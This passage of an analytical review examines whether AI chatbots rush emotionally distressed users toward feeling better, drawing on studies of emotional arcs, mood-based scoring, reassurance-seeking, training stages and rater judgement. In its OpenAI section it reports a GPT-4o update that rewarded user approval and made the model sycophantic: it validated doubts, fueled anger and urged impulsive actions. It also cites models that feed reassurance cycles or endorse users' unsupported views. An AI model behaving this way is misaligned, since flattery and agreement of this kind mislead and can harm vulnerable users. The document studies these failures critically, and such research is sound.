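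When people chatted about negative topics, their language became more positive between the first message and the last, but on positive topics such as gratitude it became slightly less positive. This is roughly what we would expect if the topic made the first message extreme and later messages drifted back toward the middle. Someone who was just asked to describe feeling very low will probably sound less miserable two messages later, whatever the reply. However, the rise on negative topics was about twice as large as the fall on positive ones, so drift may not explain all of it.

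GPT-4 may account for the rest. It sounded more positive than the person in 90% of cases, and on negative topics its tone predicted the tone of the person's next message better than the person's own previous tone did. But gloomier people got gloomier replies. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that in real conversations, companion chatbots also followed the user's emotional tone more closely than chance would predict, while staying more positive overall. So the typical chatbot seems to stay a little more cheerful than the user and adjust its tone to theirs, rather than rush them toward feeling better.

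The journal comparison has its own weaknesses. Heffner and colleagues apparently recruited the two groups separately, and the chatbot users were older on average (45, against 37). People who journaled spent about a minute on each topic, so they rated their happiness right after describing something painful, while those who chatted had several more minutes for the feeling to fade. Writing a problem down may also be what helps, and a participant in the diary study *Generative Confidants* (2026) found it useful "to type it all out". The comparison does deal with this explanation, because both of Heffner's groups did at least some writing.

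Heffner and colleagues suggest that a happier ending may not be better, because a chatbot's turn to the positive might distract people from deeper therapeutic work. They also suggest that training on human feedback could cause this turn. Their study tests neither idea, because it measures happiness only on the day of the conversation and doesn't compare versions of the model from different stages of training.

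Comparing assistants with a journal also doesn't show whether they lift people's mood faster than human listeners do, because a journal can't console anyone. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to share an emotional experience for five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger, both instructed to be supportive and empathetic. People rated the chatbot clearly higher than the stranger only if they had originally asked for a chatbot. The ratings covered empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction, but not how people's feelings changed during the conversation. If participants had also rated their mood every minute, the same design could have shown whether it improved faster with the chatbot.

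### Recorded and synthetic therapy

Several researchers have instead compared therapy sessions between people with sessions that a language model wrote. For *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one at Tencent, collected 76 videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from YouTube and Vimeo. They compared the 58 videos on the three most common problems with synthetic sessions on the same problems from the CACTUS dataset, repeating the comparison with ten different samples.

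They scored the words with a list that rates each one from −1 to +1 for valence (how negative or positive it is) and for arousal (how calm or agitated it sounds). They built each arc by averaging the scores in a ten-word window that moved forward one word at a time. They then measured how similar the arcs within each collection were, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated arcs and 1 for arcs that rise and fall together.

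| Measure | Recorded sessions | Synthetic sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's average valence | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Client's average valence | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Variation in arousal, both speakers | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Variation in valence, both speakers | 0.145 | 0.148 |
| Resemblance between counsellors' valence arcs | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Resemblance between clients' valence arcs | 0.015 | 0.215 |

The synthetic counsellors sounded more positive than the human counsellors in the recorded sessions, but the synthetic clients sounded no more positive than the human ones. Arousal varied more in the recorded sessions, while valence varied about as much in both. The synthetic and human counsellors didn't clearly differ in how quickly their language departed from its usual tone or returned to it.

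The last two rows are the most relevant to hurrying. The emotional arcs of synthetic sessions were somewhat similar to each other, while those of recorded sessions had almost nothing in common. That would happen if a model writing a session tended to follow a standard plot in which the client arrives upset, gains an insight and leaves hopeful. However, the correlations are weak, and they don't show what shape the arcs share, since sessions that all got gloomier would also resemble each other.

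These averages can also hide how a reply affects the conversation. Wang and colleagues quote a few remarks from counsellors who used calm language. In the recorded session, the counsellor says "Okay. Let's keep going". In the synthetic one, the counsellor says "Thanks for sharing that", which they describe as a conversational endpoint. The two remarks are about equally flat in tone, but only the first invites the client to continue. This is one hand-picked pair, so it illustrates what a word list can miss but doesn't show how often synthetic counsellors close a subject.

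In CACTUS, a language model wrote both sides of the conversation. The results therefore describe examples a developer might use for supervised fine-tuning, and are only weak evidence of how an assistant affects a real person. If the examples share a plot, an assistant trained on them could learn it, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

The recorded sessions may not be ordinary therapy either. The search terms included "CBT role play", and the videos averaged 16 minutes, far shorter than a usual appointment. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection and describes it as role-plays and educational demonstrations, without actual patients. Because a demonstration has to show the technique working within a few minutes, it may well be tidier than real therapy. If so, the comparison would understate how far synthetic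 sessions are from real ones.

### Ten turns and sixty

Sinha and colleagues took 14 problems from these recordings and had GPT-4o-mini play the client. Three small open models played the therapist, with instructions to choose at each turn whether to validate, ask questions that test a belief, or offer an alternative perspective. Every synthetic session lasted ten turns, compared with about sixty in the recorded sessions.

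The client's language became more positive in both the synthetic and the recorded human sessions. Only arousal changed in different directions, drifting upward in the synthetic sessions and gradually falling, with more ups and downs, in the recorded ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that synthetic sessions reproduce the shift toward positive language but lack the sustained calming and emotional depth of human ones.

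Conversation length could explain much of this. A client may well become more agitated while explaining a problem and calm down later. If the recorded clients did so, cutting their sessions off after ten turns would also show agitation rising. Sixty turns give clients more time to settle and more chances for their feelings to swing.

The way Sinha and colleagues drew the arcs adds to the difficulty. Each point is the average of all the client's turns so far, which changes at turn t by

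(new score − previous average) / t

A client who suddenly becomes 0.3 more agitated than their average would move the line by 0.03 at turn 10, but by only 0.005 at turn 60. The early part of a session therefore looks jumpier than the late part, and a lasting change of mood takes a long time to show. The late swings in the recorded sessions are more impressive because the method dampens them, and the first ten turns are a poor guide to where a session is heading. A fairer test would compare the synthetic sessions with the first ten turns of the recorded ones, or let the models continue for sixty turns.

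Sinha and colleagues set the ten-turn limit in advance, partly because models lose track of long conversations. So although the synthetic clients' valence rose within ten turns, the difference in length doesn't show how soon a model would have tried to finish.

The models' choices also give some reason to doubt that a rise in positive language means hurrying. Over 420 turns, the three models mostly chose to validate or ask questions, and chose to offer an alternative perspective only 15 times. If their replies matched these choices, the simulated clients' language became more positive with hardly any reframing. The replies may not have matched, because expert reviewers gave one model high marks for offering alternative perspectives in 35% of their ratings, though it had never chosen to do so. However, the reviewers barely agreed with each other about this.

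### Scoring support by the user's mood

Some evaluations define good support as improving the user's mood over the conversation. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) starts from the principle that effective support should move users toward positive moods or keep them there. GPT-4o plays an upset user for forty turns, and in some conversations another upsetting event happens partway through. For instance, someone who regrets their choices in life might have to face more successful peers at a family gathering. The assistant has to infer the event from what the user writes.

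A separate model estimates the user's mood after each turn. The first score is the average:

BEL = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

where s_t is the mood at turn t and T is the number of turns. BEL stands for baseline emotional level. The second score, emotional trajectory volatility or ETV, sorts moods into levels and rewards upward moves:

ETV = sum of ω(e_i) × (e_j − e_i) × (m_ij − m_ji)

The sum covers every pair of levels in which e_j is higher than e_i. Here m_ij is the proportion of times a user at the lower level moves next to the higher one, m_ji is the proportion for the opposite move, and ω gives extra weight to changes at the low end. A high ETV, despite its name, means the user's mood tends to rise and not fall back.

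It's easy to see what these formulas would do with a useful conversation that ends sad. Take three levels, with 1 for low, 2 for neutral and 3 for good, and set every weight to 1. Here are four invented conversations with the bereaved user, each with five mood readings:

| What happens | Mood | Average (BEL) | ETV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant cheers the user up | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
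| They talk about something else | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The user cries, then recovers | 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The user begins to cry and ends sad | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The last conversation scores lowest on both measures, even if the user has finally been able to grieve. Its ETV would be even worse with the real weights, because falls to a low mood count for more. The user who cries and recovers has a lower average than the one who never mentions their father. A reward based on final mood, like Tencent's, would be the same for those two conversations.

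Tan and colleagues tested 18 models and found that distracting users raised their mood faster than any other strategy. In English, this was true of every model. Distraction can be a good idea for someone who has gone over the same worry all evening, and the paper includes it as a way to reduce rumination. But it would be premature closure for someone who has just begun to say what is wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

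The framework is more reasonable as a test of whether an assistant can stay useful over a long, bad day than as a general definition of support. Most people would rather not feel worse after forty messages. Tan and colleagues also checked the mood estimates against human labels, and the estimates were about 90% accurate in English and 75% in Chinese. But the labels recorded only whether a line of dialogue sounded positive or negative, not whether the conversation had helped anyone, and in the main tests a language model wrote the lines.

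Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to design *MindEval*, which also simulates patients over many turns but grades how well the model conducts the conversation rather than the patient's mood. All 12 models they tested averaged below 4 out of 6. Under clinical criteria, a conversation that ends with the patient in tears could in principle score well, provided the grading model can recognise why it was good.

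### Repeated reassurance

Reassurance is the clearest example of why one conversation may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose someone with health anxiety asks about the same headache every night for forty nights. Each time they begin frightened, at −0.5, and leave at 0 after the assistant tells them it's nothing. The average change within a conversation is +0.5, which is an excellent result by Anthropic's method, even though the person is as frightened at the start of the fortieth night as they were on the first. A researcher would have to follow the person across conversations to notice this.

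Tests that track feelings over whole conversations seem to be very scarce. In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) asks the right question but looks at single replies. Wang turned 360 Reddit posts by people seeking reassurance into prompts and gave each to four models. GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies did things that might keep the cycle of reassurance-seeking going or help interrupt it.

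| Share of replies that | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave excessive certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Kept the user engaged in further analysis | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Pointed out the reassurance-seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

The two smaller models mostly settled the question and stopped, while GPT-5.4 and Claude tended to offer more discussion. Both responses could be harmful here, since more discussion can itself become a form of checking.

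The percentages are less reliable than the distinction. Three people who labelled a sample of 100 posts mostly agreed with GPT-5.4 about which were requests for reassurance, but nobody similarly checked its judgements of the replies, some of which it had written itself. Its standard for excessive certainty also looks too broad. One user with an intense fear of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked whether thinking about the disease could cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly said no, but this was still counted as excessive certainty. The same reply warned that reassurance helps only for a moment, then offered to go through the symptoms that were frightening the user. Wang acknowledges that testing single replies can't capture how the cycle develops. The thesis therefore shows that models readily give reassurance that could feed the cycle, but not that they make anyone more anxious.

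A case in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how hard it would be to score a longer test. A teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She knows that reassurance helps her "for maybe twelve minutes", and asks the assistant to keep her company and reassure her without trying to solve anything. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 for holding back advice, and GPT-5 scored 4.5. But GPT-4.1 also encouraged her to keep repeating comforting truths, which a therapist treating health anxiety might consider part of the problem. On the other hand, her lump is real and she is already having it checked, so a kind word while she waits may be all she needs.

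*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years. Sometimes an answer reassured the writer and they still wanted to check again. But they recall that over time they went from searching for serious illnesses to recognising familiar symptoms more calmly and getting on with what they were doing. One person's memories can't establish that ChatGPT caused this change, though they suggest that a longer test should record whether the person checks again soon after an answer, whether the same fear returns in later weeks, and what they can do while still anxious.

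## At which stage of training the habit appears

If raters' preferences make assistants hurry people, the habit should be weak after imitation training and grow during preference training. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies release only the finished model. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by researchers at Duke and Yale, examined three open models whose developers also released the intermediate versions. The researchers measured sycophancy, not hurrying, but one of their measures, emotional validation, is fairly close to comfort. In all three models, most of the emotional validation was present before preference training began.

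### Three open models, stage by stage

The models are SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), all small by current standards. Each started as a base model with no fine-tuning, then went through imitation training, followed by preference training directly on pairs of replies. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SmolLM3's developers instead blended the preference-trained model with a version specialised for long texts.

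The researchers gave every version the ELEPHANT tests, which include 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply validated the user's emotions, avoided direct guidance, or accepted the user's framing. These are the percentages for the advice requests:

| Measure and model | Base, all replies | Base, usable replies | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
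|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, SmolLM3 | 22.0 | 36.9 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Validation, OLMo 3 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Validation, Tülu 3 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 60.7 |
| Indirectness, SmolLM3 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| Indirectness, OLMo 3 | 35.3 | 58.8 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| Indirectness, Tülu 3 | 31.4 | 45.5 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Accepted framing, SmolLM3 | 79.9 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
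| Accepted framing, OLMo 3 | 85.8 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Accepted framing, Tülu 3 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

People who answered the same requests validated the user in 19.3% of replies, avoided direct guidance in 18.7% and accepted the framing in 63.3%.

Preference training lowered validation slightly in two of the models and raised it by 5.6 points in OLMo 3. The final stage hardly changed it. The other sycophancy tests, which covered factual questions and opinions, gave similar results. Across nine comparisons (three models on three sets of tests), preference training raised the score in four, by 4.2 points on average.

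Percentages close to 100 have little room to rise, so odds give a fairer comparison. Among usable replies, imitation multiplied the odds of validation by about 7.2 in SmolLM3, 5.9 in OLMo 3 and 2.4 in Tülu 3. Preference training multiplied them by about 0.7, 1.6 and 0.8 respectively, all far below the factor of 7.4 in the earlier hypothetical calculation. Perhaps the preference pairs barely favoured validation, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

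The averages don't show a notable change in one of the three models, OLMo 3. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided that they had. On these, preference training raised OLMo 3's validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and lowered its acceptance of the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. It became warmer and more likely to disagree, as one would expect if the training data rewarded comfort more than agreement. The other two models did not change this way, and SmolLM3's validation on the same posts fell by 9.7 points.

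### The trouble with base models

The rise between the base model and the imitation stage is harder to measure than the table suggests. A base model asked for advice may repeat itself, or answer and then invent another question. Such text contains little sympathy, so it scores low on validation simply because it is a poor reply. The researchers therefore had a second model pick out the replies that were coherent and addressed the user's situation. On the advice requests, only 31% of SmolLM3's base replies passed, 36% of OLMo 3's, and 48% of Tülu 3's.

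Leaving out the unusable replies shrinks the apparent effect of imitation. Tülu 3's validation then rises by only about 21 points, compared with 35 when all replies count. The remaining replies may not be typical either, since a reply that addresses someone's situation is probably warmer than one that wanders off topic. The prompts also differed, using a plain question-and-answer layout for the base models and a chat format for the later versions. A base model asked to continue a transcript from a bereavement group might well have validated more.

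Acceptance of the user's framing, by contrast, was present before imitation or preference training, since the base models already accepted it in more than 90% of their usable replies. They seem to learn this from ordinary text, although the people in the comparison accepted the framing much less often.

### Where the example replies came from

The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished answers agreeing with a user's stated opinion from answers disagreeing with it, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that pattern. The example replies and the preference data scored about the same on average in two of the models, and the preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example replies as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets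 for each model were all made up of example replies. Those datasets tended to contain invented personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased".

This is suggestive, but the number of examples doesn't measure influence, because the two kinds of training change a model in different ways. The pattern also comes from questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have little to do with grief. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, so the preferences did lean toward agreement, even though the trained models' behaviour often didn't show it.

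A bigger problem is that stronger commercial models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote a sizable share of the example replies. Suppose raters at one company favoured warm replies, its assistant learned to write them, and developers then trained an open model on thousands of its answers. The open model would pick up the habit during imitation, but the raters would still have caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it can't rule this out, so its results show when these three models learned to validate people but not where the habit began.

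### What a test of hurrying would look like

Neither validation nor indirectness shows that a reply is hurrying someone. A reply can validate a feeling and then go straight to a question, and it can avoid direct guidance either by asking a question or by introducing five coping tips with "you might consider". Preference training could therefore have made all three models quicker to console or advise without changing any number in the table.

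The same released versions would allow a proper test. Researchers could write pairs of conversations, one in which the user has said only that their father died and they feel nothing, and one in which the user has explained what troubles them and asks what to do. Each version of the model would write the next few replies, with a cap on length. Labellers would mark the first reassurance, reframe, piece of advice or goodbye, and whether the user had said what was wrong by then. If a version gave advice to 80% of users in the first situation and 85% in the second, it would be hurrying people, whereas rates of 20% and 85% would mean it was waiting until they were ready.

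Comparing these gaps before and after preference training would show whether that stage makes hurrying worse. To account for the copied replies, a developer could train one version of a model on examples that people wrote and another on a commercial assistant's answers, then give both the same preference training. Qi's experiment with KokoroChat suggests that the choice of examples would matter a lot, since imitating human counsellors was enough to teach a model to reply briefly.

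### When OpenAI rewarded user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on rewarding a model for approval from the people who had the conversation.

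OpenAI normally combines several rewards, covering things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeable reply 0.3 below a franker one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. With the main reward alone, an even starting split and β at 0.1, the trained model would give the agreeable reply about 5% of the time. If the thumbs reward gets 40% of the weight, the gap becomes

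0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

and the share rises to about 55%. The main reward still disapproves as much as before, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

According to OpenAI, the model updated with the new reward went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". This fits poorly with the idea that approval pulls assistants toward good feelings, because an assistant trained to bring relief would have tried to soothe the anger. The model apparently went along with whatever the user expressed, as the agreement explanation predicts.

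The two can be reconciled, because being agreed with can feel good even when the subject is infuriating. A furious user might enjoy the conversation more if the assistant confirms their fury. The episode is therefore clearer evidence against a pull toward calm or cheerful replies than against a pull toward whatever pleases the user at that moment. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Anderson and colleagues make the same complaint about preference training, although their example is a user whom the assistant comforts too easily.

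The update's effects are hard to attribute to one cause because it also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and included no measurements of how often the model fueled anger or consoled people. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when they placed a profile of the user just before the message, with no further training. Some of what users experience may therefore come from what the assistant knows about them, which a comparison of training stages would not detect.

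### What OpenAI's written guidance asks for

Developers also write down how they want assistants to behave. In the October 2025 version of its public Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) advises fairly plainly against hurrying. When users discuss their mental health, the assistant should acknowledge their feelings, avoid unrealistic reassurance and not pretend to know what they are going through. It should help them feel heard and explore their experience instead of concentrating on "fixing" the problem. It should also offer resources or referrals, but "never change or quit the conversation".

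The Spec illustrates this with a user who says they might kill themselves. One of the three replies it marks as wrong offers early reassurance by telling the user there is much to live for. The other two end the conversation, one by proposing another subject and one by offering little more than a disclaimer and a hotline.

The replies that the Spec *approves* are less patient. In one example, a user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to friends who never understand them. The approved reply says sorry, warns that cutting everyone off might make the user lonelier, points out that friends who don't understand may still care, and asks "Have you thought about telling them how you feel". It reframes the situation and makes a suggestion but never asks what happened. The example is meant to show an assistant supporting someone's friendships, and it does, but a model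 that learned from it would still learn to reframe first.

The approved reply to the suicidal user also asks no questions. It sympathises, suggests talking to someone trusted, lists two crisis services and ends by saying that asking for help is courageous. Listing the crisis services is clearly right, but the reply lacks an invitation to keep talking, which the clinicians in Sentio's account considered part of the minimum.

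OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and handling false premises. They list no change to the mental health guidance for adults, though both updates included small unspecified edits. That guidance is a default, so a user who wants only practical tips for the funeral can ask for them. A company building a companion app on OpenAI's models could also override it by telling the assistant to keep users cheerful.

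### How written guidance gets into a model

A document like this affects users only if training or instructions put it into practice. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to give the Spec to researchers and raters working on training from human feedback, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. By 2025, OpenAI considered agreement with the Spec, among other things, when designing rewards. The text then affects the model through a reward, as it did when Claude graded replies against Anthropic's principles, so written instructions and preferences aren't fully separate causes. The wording can also introduce new preferences, as it did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with grading instructions.

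OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models may not behave as the Spec describes. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that make it behave badly elsewhere. No single training method teaches all the behaviours. The Spec's advice to explore a person's experience is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT does so.

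OpenAI has trained some responses to distress more directly. Since early 2023, it has taught its models to acknowledge the feelings of people who mention hurting themselves and to steer them toward help. In October 2025, OpenAI described working with clinicians to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people toward professional care. That training makes sense for a crisis, but if it also shaped responses to ordinary sadness, the bereaved user might get soothing words and a therapist's number that developers intended for someone in much greater danger. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations, which suggests it takes this risk seriously.

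Instructions can also change behaviour without retraining. When GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's message, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. Style adjustments could matter too. A May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to reduce overlong replies and bullet points, which might shorten the list of coping steps even if OpenAI didn't have grief in mind.

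### Which explanations gain and which lose

The evidence makes example replies a somewhat more likely source of the habit, and raters a somewhat less likely one, mainly for validation. It also makes a general tendency toward cheerfulness less likely than a tendency to match whatever the user already feels. None of it measures hurrying directly, so the changes below are modest.

| Finding | Preferences reward quick relief | Preferences reward agreement | The habit comes from elsewhere |
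|---|---|---|---|
| Open models learn most of their validation during imitation | Weaker, unless the examples passed on earlier raters' preferences | Little bearing | Stronger, with the same exception |
| Base models already accept the user's framing | Little bearing | Weaker as the origin of agreement | Stronger |
| Preference training made OLMo 3 warmer but readier to disagree | Slightly stronger | Weaker | Slightly weaker |
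| GPT-4o fed anger and doubt after OpenAI rewarded user approval | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker, if the new reward was responsible |
| OpenAI's rules discourage reassurance and fixing | Little bearing | Little bearing | Weaker for written rules as the cause |
| OpenAI's approved replies reframe or advise without asking first | Little bearing | Little bearing | Stronger, if training uses such replies |

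## Whether users and raters can recognise good support

Preference training can only teach a model what its raters notice. If raters can't tell a reply that acknowledges someone's distress from one that hurries them past it, their choices won't reflect that difference, and the model will learn from other differences between the replies. Most preference data come from people who weren't asked to look for anything in particular. Chi and colleagues asked readers to look for specific qualities, and found that ordinary readers missed much of what trained raters saw.

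### Replies from a friend and from a therapist

Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times: once with no special instructions, once after being told it was the writer's close friend, and once after being told it was the writer's licensed therapist. About half the posts came from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The table shows how the friend and therapist prompts changed the amount of soothing, reframing and endorsing, which the study calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

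| Change from the default replies, in standard deviations | Friend prompt | Therapist prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both prompts made the replies more soothing, but the "friend" replies agreed more with the writer's view of events, while the "therapist" replies questioned it more. The extra agreement rarely sounded heated and mostly consisted of stating guesses about other people's motives as fact, as in the scoring guide's example "They clearly don't respect you."

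These shifts are small, and length explains part of them. After Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in soothing between friend and therapist was no longer reliable, though the gap in endorsement grew to 0.43. People who were venting also got more soothing (by 0.58) and more endorsement (by 0.31) than people who wanted advice, as one would expect if the model gives people the response they seem to want.

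### What ordinary raters missed

Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 American adults each read one post with its three replies, not knowing that a language model had written the replies. They looked for the same behaviours and rated how helpful each reply was. Each reply got about three lay ratings, and a behaviour counted as present if most of those raters saw it.

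| Behaviour | Agreement between the trained raters (1 is perfect) | Lay majority saw it when both trained raters had | Lay majority saw none when neither trained rater had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

The 60% for endorsement is 18 cases out of 30, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. So endorsement wasn't clearly harder to spot than reframing. The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, which means the 30 cases are probably the more obvious ones.

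Lay raters made the opposite mistake with comfort, seeing it in 41% of the cases where the trained raters agreed there was none. This mistake may matter more to the question of whether assistants hurry people, because a rater who mistakes a warm tone for comfort has little reason to check whether the reply responded to what the person said.

The lay raters found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that such ratings hide differences a developer would want to know about. But if raters really were indifferent, their choices wouldn't push a model toward endorsement.

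Raters may slightly prefer the friend's reply. The friend's estimated lead over the therapist was 0.10 points, and the data are consistent with a lead of up to 0.27. If the difference between one rater's scores for the two replies has a standard deviation of 1 point, a lead of 0.10 means that the friend's reply wins about 54% of comparisons. If the model starts out equally likely to write like either one and β is 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, the trained model would write like the friend about 83% of the time. Chi and colleagues counted the two as equivalent if their scores were within half a point of each other, a margin wide enough to include a preference that training could turn into a habit.

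These people were also judging replies to someone else's trouble. That makes them reasonable stand-ins for paid raters, but less so for users.

### Whether a reframe in the first reply is hurried

Each of the three reframing behaviours appeared in 68% to 85% of GPT-5.6's first replies. Most writers therefore got a new interpretation, an explanation of their reaction or a gentle disagreement before they had said anything more. Responding this way to the bereaved user after one sentence about feeling nothing would be premature closure.

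Reddit posts, however, are usually longer than one sentence and tend to tell the whole story, and half of these were on forums where people ask what to do. The scoring also counts mild forms of reframing. One of its examples is "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?", and the writer can answer no. It also counts telling people who blame themselves that they did nothing wrong, which many friends would say.

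The figure therefore shows that GPT-5.6 reframes by default, but not how often it does so too soon. Finding that out would mean checking whether each writer had already said in the post what was troubling them. Because Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, they also couldn't tell whether the model would drop an interpretation that the writer rejected, as Eve's therapist eventually did.

The scoring guide could reward hurrying if a developer used it for training. It gives its highest mark for validation to a reply that names a fear the person hasn't mentioned. Its best example of calming is a reply that promises "this feeling, as intense as it is, will pass." A reply can count as amplifying emotion, which is part of Endorse, if it serves to "extend the focus on the distressing material", as the question "What is the nothing like?" does. An assistant trained to score high on Soothe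 and low on Endorse might guess at feelings, promise that they will pass and avoid asking about them.

### What users say they want

Some users complain of being hurried. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations between 109 people and several chatbots, on tasks ranging from writing help to distressing situations. People said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had perceived. They wanted far more empathy for personal problems than for learning a skill.

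A common complaint about conversations that felt unempathetic was that the chatbot suggested solutions before acknowledging and understanding people's feelings. People also disliked repetitive responses and noticed that empathy often faded after the early turns. The comments are listed without counts and come from conversations that had already disappointed people, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they do suggest that some users would mark a hurried reply down if they were asked to rate it. Perceived empathy had a correlation of 0.64 with satisfaction, although satisfied people may rate everything more kindly.

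Shayegani and colleagues then tried to train models to give people the empathy they wanted. They had GPT-4o rewrite conversations to show it and used the results to fine-tune adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. In a sample conversation, a person with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy drug works. The adapted model praises them for educating themselves, says "But don't worry, I am here to help you navigate this information", and calls their effort amazing. The person hadn't mentioned worrying in that message. Users had asked for acknowledgement in their comments, and somewhere in the process of turning those comments into a trained model, this became reassurance and praise.

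The researchers report that the adapters closed about 73% of the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they got. They calculated this figure with their own reward model, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's ratings, and no users rated the new replies.

### Preferences that therapists checked

Therapists might make better raters, since they are trained to notice when a client isn't ready. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsychoCounsel-Preference, a dataset of about 36,000 comparisons that they describe as aligned with professional therapists' preferences, although GPT-4o made the choices. The researchers collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counselling and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria,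 and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at least a point. Two therapists checked 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice 92% of the time and the other 85%.

Four of the criteria are basic: empathy, relevance, clarity and safety. The others are whether the reply encourages self-exploration, supports the client's autonomy and confidence, and suits the client's stage of change. Under the last criterion, a client who is still unsure should get help exploring their thoughts, and one who has already made changes should get help keeping them up. Judging this is close to judging whether the client is ready to move on. But each item contains only one client message, so GPT-4o had to guess the stage from about 370 characters on average.

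It is hard to tell whether these criteria reward exploration or only polish, because the small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the comparisons improved at both. Therapists compared its replies with GPT-4o's. For encouraging self-exploration, they preferred the trained model in all 100 pairs with no length limit, and in 94 of another 100 where the replies were of similar length. In the pairs with no limit, the trained model wrote more, and the therapists found GPT-4o clearer in 80.

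In the published example, a client who fears being poisoned mentions "other symptoms" without saying what they are. Both models' replies include a question about the symptoms. The trained model's reply also includes an offer of a safe space, admiration for the client's courage, a mention of a heavy burden and a suggestion of grounding techniques. Zhang and colleagues credit this reply with deeper acknowledgement and a more collaborative invitation to explore. A less charitable reading is that both replies contain the same useful question and the winning one adds more sympathy.

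Averaging seven scores encourages this. Suppose "What is the nothing like?" earns 5 for exploration, clarity and safety, 4 for relevance and stage, 3 for autonomy and 2 for empathy, for an average of 4.0. A long reply that earns 3 for clarity and 5 for everything else averages 4.7. Because the gap is less than a point, the dataset would exclude this pair, so a model trained on it would seldom see a good short reply compared with a good long one.

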